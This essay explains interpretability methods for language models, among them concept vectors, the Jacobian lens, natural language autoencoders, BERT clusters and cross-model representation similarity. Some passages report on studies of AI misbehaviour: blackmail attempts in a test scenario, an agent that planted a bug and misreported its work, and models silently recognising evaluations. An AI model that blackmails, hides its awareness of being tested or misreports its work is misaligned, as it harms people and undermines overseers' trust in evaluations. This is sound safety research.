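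## Translating Claude's unspoken concepts into words

Like other sparse autoencoder features, the toxic persona feature had no name until researchers read the passages that activated it. Other methods translate a model's activations into words more directly, and they require different amounts of input from the researcher. To compute a concept vector, a researcher names the concept and collects examples. The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' outputs, requires only the model's vocabulary. A natural language autoencoder generates free text.

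### Vectors for 512 named concepts

The food direction in the toy model and the emotion directions in Claude were both concept vectors. In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues computed such vectors with a recursive feature machine, which can handle concepts that don't simply increase along one direction. They published a larger study in *Science* in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the larger study covered 512 concepts, including fears (of marriage or buttons), moods, favourite places and personas such as Ada Lovelace. To compute a vector for "conspiracy theorist", the researchers would use 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones.

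The recursive feature machine classifies a new activation by comparing it with the labelled ones. It measures the similarity of two activations $x$ and $z$ as

$$K_M(x,z)=\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-z)^{T}M(x-z)}\right).$$

The constant $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts. At first, all directions count equally. The program fits a predictor $f$ and finds its gradient at each of the $n$ labelled activations, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction most. From these gradients it computes a new matrix,

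$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{T},$$

then fits the predictor again. After several rounds, the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue becomes the concept vector.

Suppose activations have two numbers, and the gradients at two examples are (2, 0.5) and (−2, 0.5). The prediction depends mainly on the first number but rises with it in one place and falls in the other, as it would for a concept that applies only in the middle of a range. Averaging the gradients gives (0, 0.5), which misses the first number completely. The formula gives

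$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix},$$

whose main eigenvector is (1, 0). In the next round, a difference in the first number counts four times as much as an equal difference in the second.

The advantage of recursive feature machines over simpler methods can be small. On one test of detecting false statements, recursive feature machines reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations were right 93.8% of the time, and linear regression on the same activations was right 92.9% of the time. GPT-4o was right 65.2% of the time when the researchers simply asked it to judge the text. Most of the gain over GPT-4o therefore came from training a classifier on activations, not from the choice of classifier.

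Beaglehole and colleagues steer a model by adding the concept vector to its activations at every layer and token. This way, they made models answer English questions in Mandarin, and rewrite Python programs in JavaScript when the prompt asked them only to restate the program. The researchers ran 15 of the JavaScript programs that GPT-4o had given top marks. Fourteen worked and passed at least five tests, and the last one worked after they deleted a stray bracket.

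It is puzzling that a direction that detects a concept can also steer a model. English and Chinese are trivial to tell apart because their characters differ, so a direction that separates them needn't make a model translate. Beaglehole and colleagues consider the link between detection and steering an open question. The link isn't universal, since Arad and colleagues found many features that respond to a word without making the model produce it.

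A vector for "fear of buttons" also doesn't establish that the model has a separate category for that fear. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports vectors for 1,036 concepts, computed from stories, and estimates how many independent directions they amount to in a Qwen model. Their participation ratio, which would be 10 if their variation were spread equally over ten directions, was 10.3. Weaker directions may still distinguish similar concepts, but much of the variation lies along a few shared scales. The strongest scale is related to sentiment. It closely matches the average of all the concept vectors, which has a cosine of about 0.3 with a sentiment direction computed from product or film reviews. Steering with a vector may therefore change more than the concept it is named for.

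### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Researchers who don't know which concept to look for can start from the words the model can output. The logit lens, an older method, applies the model's last step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. This step scores every token with the unembedding vectors. Each layer only adds to the stream, so a word the model is about to produce may already be visible there. But the direction for a concept can change from layer to layer, and in early layers the logit lens mostly gives meaningless lists of tokens.

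Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for these changes. Their Jacobian lens uses the average effect that an activation has on what the model says now or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The lens for that layer is the matrix

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

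Computing and using it takes three steps:

1. Make a tiny change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and follow its effect through the remaining layers to the final stream at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The fraction in the formula is this effect. It is a matrix, called a Jacobian, because each number in the first stream can affect each number in the last.
2. Average the matrices over many pairs of tokens and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. This leaves one fixed matrix per layer.
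3. To read a new activation $h_\ell$, multiply it by that matrix and apply the model's usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" rescales the result, $W_U$ contains the unembedding vectors, and softmax turns the scores into values that add up to 1. The researcher reads the tokens with the highest values. If $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

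The averaging in step 2 separates the model's lasting disposition to say a word from its use of a concept in one prompt. Suppose a direction represents spiders. In a prompt about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the direction raises the score of "eight" by 2.0 and that of "spider" by only 0.1, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would label the direction "eight". Suppose also that only one context in a hundred is about legs. In the others, strengthening the direction has no effect on "eight" and raises "spider" by 0.4 on average. Across all contexts, the average increase is 0.02 for "eight" and about 0.4 for "spider", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

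In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the paper, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call this averaging "the conceptual heart of the method". Both are neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, and a person can report that part in words. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the directions the lens finds have a similar role in Claude. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

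### Claude counts to five

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model outputs only the count, but in the middle layers the lens shows words that identify the task as counting, along with "halfway" and "done" as the count proceeds. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" are also near the top of the lens's list. In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaces these words.

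"Halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the lens isn't just repeating nearby text. The word "consciousness" is weaker evidence of anything unusual, because the prompt is a request for introspection and the readout means only that the activation would make the model more likely to say that word in an average context.

A readout of many words can also stand for a single category. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens directions are typically active at once. But when they gave Claude lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present at any point. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present once Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. After the list changed from animals to colours, the animals quickly disappeared. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that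 the 25 directions are often facets of one object or scene. Someone who sees "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in a readout should probably take them as one category, even if no word for that category appears.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Stronger evidence comes from changing Claude's unspoken concepts. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer became 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

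Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

The researchers also built a probe for each unspoken concept, without using the lens, from prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split the probe's direction into a part that a combination of 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original strengths. Most of what the probe found was therefore present in the activations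 but had little effect on the answer, like the information in the toy model's twin.

Other tasks do use information outside the lens. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French", it named French as the language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must also represent the language in another form that the swap didn't change.

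### Reasoning without the lens directions

To test what the model can do without these representations, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to output next, because removing those could damage the answer without affecting the reasoning.

In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, while performance on multiple-choice questions, grammar judgement and sentiment classification hardly declined. A model can thus use its sentiment category to sort reviews without having the relevant words available in this form. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out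 its working than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

Gurnee and colleagues propose that the lens directions matter when the model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever computation the prompt calls for, and matter less in automatic processing. But they can't tell in advance which kind of processing a given task involves, and they define "automatic" partly by whether the model can still do the task after the lens directions are removed.

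Researchers also tried to put words into the model's silent reasoning by training it on what it would say if interrupted. They fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when asked to pause, then tested it without asking it to pause. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. After the fine-tuning, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens, and removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22.

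### What post-training changed

The base model already has these directions and uses them, so pretraining is enough to produce them. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changed which words the lens shows and when. In one example, a user says they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. Before post-trained Claude finishes reading the sentence, the lens shows "safe" for a dose of 1,000 milligrams and "dangerous" for 8,000. In the base model, the lens shows "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion directions also distinguished safe from dangerous doses, and the difference between the base and post-trained models suggests that part of that reaction comes from post-training.

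The same thing happened with nine messages that mentioned a death in passing. Both models wrote sympathetic replies, but words such as "sorry" and "grief" tended to appear earlier in the post-trained model, while it was still reading the message. Post-training seems to have made the model apply existing concepts from the assistant's point of view. The researchers chose these small sets of examples because they expected a reaction, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens.

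Some readouts suggest that the post-trained model also tracks its own behaviour. When researchers started its answer with an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When they told it not to think about something while copying a sentence, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the base model. The researchers have not shown that failing to follow this instruction causes the word to appear. The instruction itself might do so, so the word is not clear evidence of frustration.

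In the blackmail test that Sofroniew and colleagues also used, the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and similar words, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The model still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

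### An autoencoder with sentences in the middle

A list of words doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a story about an eight-year-old who is afraid of them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to write descriptions instead of word lists. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the middle of the network is ordinary text.

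It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, $V$, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor, $R$, sees only that description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

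The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. If that error is 0.5 and the reconstruction's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

The reconstructor and the verbalizer are trained together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, since a small change to its weights makes a small change to its output. The verbalizer chooses whole words, and the error can't pass backwards through those choices, so it is trained with reinforcement learning instead. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty also limits how far its writing drifts from its initial style.

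Copies of the original model couldn't do this at first. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and describe what a language model might be thinking at the end of each. Fine-tuning both parts on these descriptions gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

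### Checking the descriptions

The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case the model answered in Russian. Nobody had thought to build a probe for whether the model took the user to be Russian, but the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

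Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. Its score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information didn't depend on exact wording.

The researchers also edited descriptions to steer the model. In one test, Claude was given the first line of a couplet. The line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match, then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In a second test, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description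 made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edited words did not name the answer, but the original behaviour depended heavily on small details of the prompt.

The descriptions also suggest that models often recognise tests without saying so. Graders found signs that the model recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work showed such signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. These two results support using the rates to compare tests, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model was 20% confident it was being tested.

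### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Many statements in the descriptions are wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. In the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about a text's theme were supported, but only 28% of those about people or other named things and 24% of those about details. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them by other means.

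Training does little to prevent such errors, because its error measure never compares a description with the truth. Suppose the verbalizer writes "chess" whenever the activation is about foxes, and "foxes" whenever it is about chess. If the reconstructor has learned the same exchange, it recovers every activation perfectly. In general, let $\pi$ be any reversible way of replacing descriptions with other descriptions. A verbalizer that writes $\pi(V(h))$ and a reconstructor that first undoes the replacement give

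$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(V(h)))\big)=R(V(h)),$$

so the error is exactly the same. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose the exchange either, since a paraphrase of a description about chess is still about chess. What keeps the words close to their usual meanings is mainly the starting point: two models that already know English, the initial descriptions and the penalty for drifting away.

In 2026, other researchers tested how much depends on those initial descriptions by training two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Claude wrote plausible guesses about what the model was thinking for the first autoencoder and deliberately implausible ones for the second. After joint training, their scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68. But when a newer Claude model judged their descriptions of new texts, it rated 99.3% of the second autoencoder's statements implausible. The first did better, but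 its share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training.

A few true words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude wrote implausible guesses, it usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and much of the activation depends on the latest token. An autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each guess, which describes that token, reached 0.67. False statements might also vary consistently with the text, as in the swapping of foxes and chess, which would let the reconstructor learn what they stand for.

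Joint training removed words that carried no information. When the researchers ended every initial description with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the demand disappeared within about the first 100 of roughly 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help tell them apart. Training can leave in false statements that vary with the activation, because those can help tell activations apart.

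These experiments used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup for that model. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more supported statements despite a lower reconstruction score of about 0.61. This is further evidence that the score is a poor guide to whether a description is true. A description needs a separate test, such as finding the faulty training examples in the Russian case.

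### Concepts without a word

The Jacobian lens has a separate direction for each token, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but has no single direction for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Gurnee and colleagues are developing versions for longer phrases. Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Those layers may contain no concepts the model could put into words, or they may contain such concepts in a form that the averaged matrix can't translate.

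Even in the middle layers, a word's direction may not match the category the model uses. Swapping one country for another usually changed Claude's answers about capitals and languages as expected, but swapping number words often failed. The model may handle small numbers outside the lens directions, or its categories for them may differ from the words.

Suppose a model grouped polite refusals with expired coupons because similar text tends to follow both. The lens might show "sorry" and "expired", and a reader could easily mistake these for two separate concepts or dismiss one as noise. A natural language autoencoder could describe the whole group, but only if its verbalizer had learned to do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say some information might be impossible to put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that the model can detect but not report. Their descriptions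 leave 20 to 40% of the variation in activations unexplained, and this remainder could include such categories as well as noise.

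## Categories without a human name, and whether separate models share them

The grouping of polite refusals with expired coupons is a made-up example. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) looked for real groupings that nobody had named in advance. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, they used a clustering program to group BERT's activations, and only then asked people what the members of each group had in common.

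### A thousand clusters from BERT

Dalvi and colleagues took 250,000 sentences from news articles and recorded BERT's final-layer activations for about 210,000 words in context, leaving out very common words and words that occurred only once. They put each occurrence in its own group, then repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the spread within groups, until 1,000 groups were left. Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen groups, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful.

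The researchers also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing linguistic categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same label. They found that 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation, while no other scheme matched more than 10%. Merging the part-of-speech labels into nine broad ones raised the share matching a part of speech from 30% to 50%, so many of the unmatched clusters differed from the existing categories only in how finely they divided the words. For example, one contained verbs in several forms.

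Other clusters reflected distinctions that the standard labels lack. BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, though a part-of-speech tagger labels both as cardinal numbers. It also separated land, sea and flying animals. One cluster combined "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". BERT placed "housekeeping" with such words even in a headline that praised welfare staff for good housekeeping and had nothing to do with women.

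The 87.1% is not the share of BERT's internal categories that people can understand. A clustering program returns as many clusters as researchers ask for, and the annotators did not judge any artificially mixed clusters as a control. The study also did not test whether these groupings affect BERT's output, so BERT may not use some of them.

### A word, a phrase or neither

Some of the clusters match a human category that has a word, such as "verb", while others match one that needs a phrase, such as "decimal numbers that are percentages". English has no single word for these numbers, probably because people rarely need one, but people can still tell them from prices. A missing word is therefore poor evidence that a model thinks in an alien way.

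A grouping that people don't make at all would be more surprising. The 36 clusters without a clear meaning are candidates, but they may have more ordinary explanations. The program's clusters may not match BERT's real categories, or the annotators may have missed a connection, as researchers once did with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Researchers would have to run the extension and effect tests on such a cluster to show that BERT has a category people lack.

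### Where a penguin belongs

A model and a person can also use the same category and organise it differently. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with the results of three classic psychological studies from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds.

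They clustered each model's vectors for the items into as many groups as people had used, then scored how well the two groupings agreed, from 0 (the level expected by chance) to 1 (identical). The models reached about 0.55 on average at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. This fits Weller and colleagues' finding that gap-filling models are good at classification. The much older word2vec and GloVe did about as well as recent language models.

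Agreement on typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the similarity between the vectors for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". In the input vectors, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most next-token models. But a model could represent typicality along some other direction, which this comparison would miss.

The paper's boldest claim is that models compress categories efficiently while people preserve more meaning. It rests on a score that adds two costs, where lower is better:

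$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\log_2 N-\frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c}_{\text{complexity}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2}_{\text{distortion}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $n_c$ is the number in category $c$, $e_i$ is an item's vector and $\bar e_c$ is the category's average vector. Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. Distortion is how far the items' vectors lie from their category's average vector. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

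A made-up example shows why this comparison favours the models. Suppose one scale arranges animals by habitat, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 5 and seal at 6. Another arranges them by anatomy, with robin and sparrow at 0, penguin at 1 and seal at 5.

| Grouping | Complexity | Total score by habitat | Total score by anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
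| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 4.31 | 0.98 |

Each grouping scores better on the measure that suits it. Shani and colleagues measured distortion in each model's own vectors, and the clustering method they used works by reducing that distortion, so the human categories had little chance of scoring better. A fairer test would also score both groupings in a space built from people's judgements of similarity. The efficiency score had no significant correlation with the models' results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

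### The case for new words

If a model's version of a category differs from the human one, the human word for it can mislead. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that researchers coin new words instead. Hewitt and colleagues consider "sentiment" a reasonable label for the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found, but say a new name would remind researchers that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in undiscovered ways. New words can also combine with old ones, just as "house" and "boat" combine in "houseboat".

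One objection Hewitt and colleagues answer is that existing words are enough, since a longer description can always replace a missing word. They accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are hard to use. For example, it would be hard to talk about houses if we had to describe one every time we mentioned it. This reply makes new words a convenience, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

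Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen once models surpass people, because a system that can do what nobody else can may well use concepts nobody else has. They disagree with the objection that the gap will close by itself because larger models share more and more human concepts. A complete map of a model's circuits may not remove the need for new words either, though some argue it would. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't properly understand how it works.

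The researchers also tried the idea on Google's Gemma. They froze the model's weights, added a new word to the vocabulary and trained only that word's vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one experiment, the word stood for variety. When Gemma was asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, its guess was nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. With the new word in the prompt, the guesses varied much more and that chance rose sharply.

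That experiment taught the model a human concept. Only one started from the model's own judgments, training a new word on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma produced ones it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, although the training had never paired the word with "not". The word can therefore combine with others, but "answers that Gemma rates highly" already describes it, so the experiment doesn't establish that Gemma has a concept people lack.

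### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess provides a better example of machine concepts that people have to learn. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts in three steps:

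1. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse sequences it had considered. They then looked for a direction $v$, using as few activations as possible, that was at least as strong along the preferred sequence at every move: $v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}$.
2. They took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if the checkpoint improved on the others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
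3. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

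In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour helped because the pawn's new position weakened Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. Schut and colleagues could describe such plans only roughly, and they suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. The grandmasters could still begin to learn these concepts from examples, without names for them.

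The study was small and had no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involved giving up material for space. Because the second step kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans would be unable to learn.

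### Do two models have the same neighbours?

A grouping found in BERT or AlphaZero might be specific to that model. To test whether other models share it, researchers compare which inputs each model represents as similar. Comparing lists of features from two models would not settle the question, because even two feature dictionaries trained on the same model can differ.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive. To compare two models, they find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input in each model and calculate the share that the models have in common. Suppose a vision model receives six photographs, a language model receives their captions, and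 $k$ is 2.

| Input | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, owl | dog, owl | 2 |
| dog | cat, owl | cat, car | 1 |
| owl | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| car | van, boat | van, dog | 1 |
| van | car, boat | car, boat | 2 |
| boat | van, car | van, car | 2 |

The models share 10 of 12 neighbours, for a score of 0.83. Unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs, which is 0.4 here.

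Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, so any one pair of layers would score about 0.01 by chance. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which is far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differed. The researchers leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of important differences.

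Their theoretical argument builds on pointwise mutual information, the measure of association that word2vec learns. They assume a world of separate events, each with exactly one image and one word. The images of any two events occur together as often as their words do, so the associations in the two kinds of data are identical. A model that learns these associations from images should arrange the events in the same way as one that learns them from words.

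Colours give some support to this idea. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and colour words by their similarity in language models. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours. But most things don't have exactly one image and one word. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and captions leave out some of what is visible in a solar eclipse. As expected, longer and more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models.

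### Translating between models without a dictionary

Some models turn a passage of text into a single vector, called an embedding. Two such models can produce completely different numbers for the same passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's embeddings into another's, without ever giving it both models' embeddings of the same text.

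Vec2vec receives a million vectors from each model, with different passages used for each set. It learns to map both sets into a shared space and out again. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the second network can't distinguish. This alone could match the overall distribution of vectors while mixing up individual passages, so training also requires that a vector translated to the other model's space and back ends up near where it started, and that translation preserves the distances between passages.

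The researchers tested whether a translated vector was closer to the correct passage's vector than to any of 8,191 others. Between models from different families, it was closest in 82 to 100% of cases on text like the training text, while untranslated vectors almost never matched. On medical records, the rate fell to between 1 and 60%. It ranged from 0 to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, which learned partly from images. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

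Three of the models were based on BERT, and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time without any translation. The three probably started from the same pretrained weights, since a shared architecture alone can still produce differently rotated spaces.

The success of vec2vec is strong evidence that models from different families share structure in how they represent ordinary text. It also creates a security risk. For some pairs of models, the researchers recovered information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails using only the emails' translated vectors.

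### How much agreement is left after correction

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measures of similarity can make larger models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Many of these measures compare every dimension of one model with every dimension of the other. For a fixed number of inputs, more dimensions produce more chance correlations, so the score expected from unrelated models rises roughly in proportion to their width.

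Deeper models also tend to score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, chance alone would typically put the highest about 2.6 standard deviations above average in the first case and 3.5 in the second. The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar.

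To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that, for example, the caption for a cat went with the photograph of a boat. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, with many such shuffles, and counted only similarity above what shuffling could produce. The apparent convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. In the example with six photographs, a cat's nearest neighbour could be a dog in both models even if the distance between cats and vans differed.

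This result supports a weaker form of the hypothesis, which Gröger and colleagues name after Aristotle, and it makes the choice of measure important. Huh and colleagues had switched to comparing nearest neighbours after a measure of overall structure showed only a very weak trend. They reasoned that the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that better-performing models are more similar only under the nearest-neighbour measure.

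Philosophical critics doubt that "reality" is the right name for what models share. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but argues that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot establish what a representation is about. If two models respond similarly to wolves and to huskies in snow, the shared pattern could stand for wolves, snowy scenes or either animal. The paper recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks, which is also the purpose of the effect test.

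### The world, the text or the architecture

Similar architectures are the least likely explanation for agreement on broad categories. Word2vec and GloVe are much simpler than transformers, yet their groupings matched human categories about as well. Counts of neighbouring pixels in photographs were enough to produce the arrangement of colours. Shared starting weights are a more plausible explanation, as the three models based on BERT suggest.

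Shared training text is harder to rule out as an explanation. Language models learn from many of the same web pages, and common data can make very different networks behave alike, as the biographies did in Steed and colleagues' experiment. Agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence that their categories reflect the world. Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence, but it could still reflect human choices, because people decide what to photograph and, for some vision models, which labels to use.

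AlphaZero never saw a human game of chess, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could detect many human chess concepts in its activations. AlphaZero and human players follow the same rules, so the structure of a subject can evidently lead separate learners to some of the same categories. But the researchers had to name those concepts before they could probe for them, and few subjects have rules as exact as those of chess.

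The explanation probably varies by category. Seasons exist whether or not anyone writes about them, and they can explain why models represent the months in a circle. A model's association of "nurse" with women reflects both who works as a nurse and how people write about nurses, and either could lead models from different suppliers to make the same errors.

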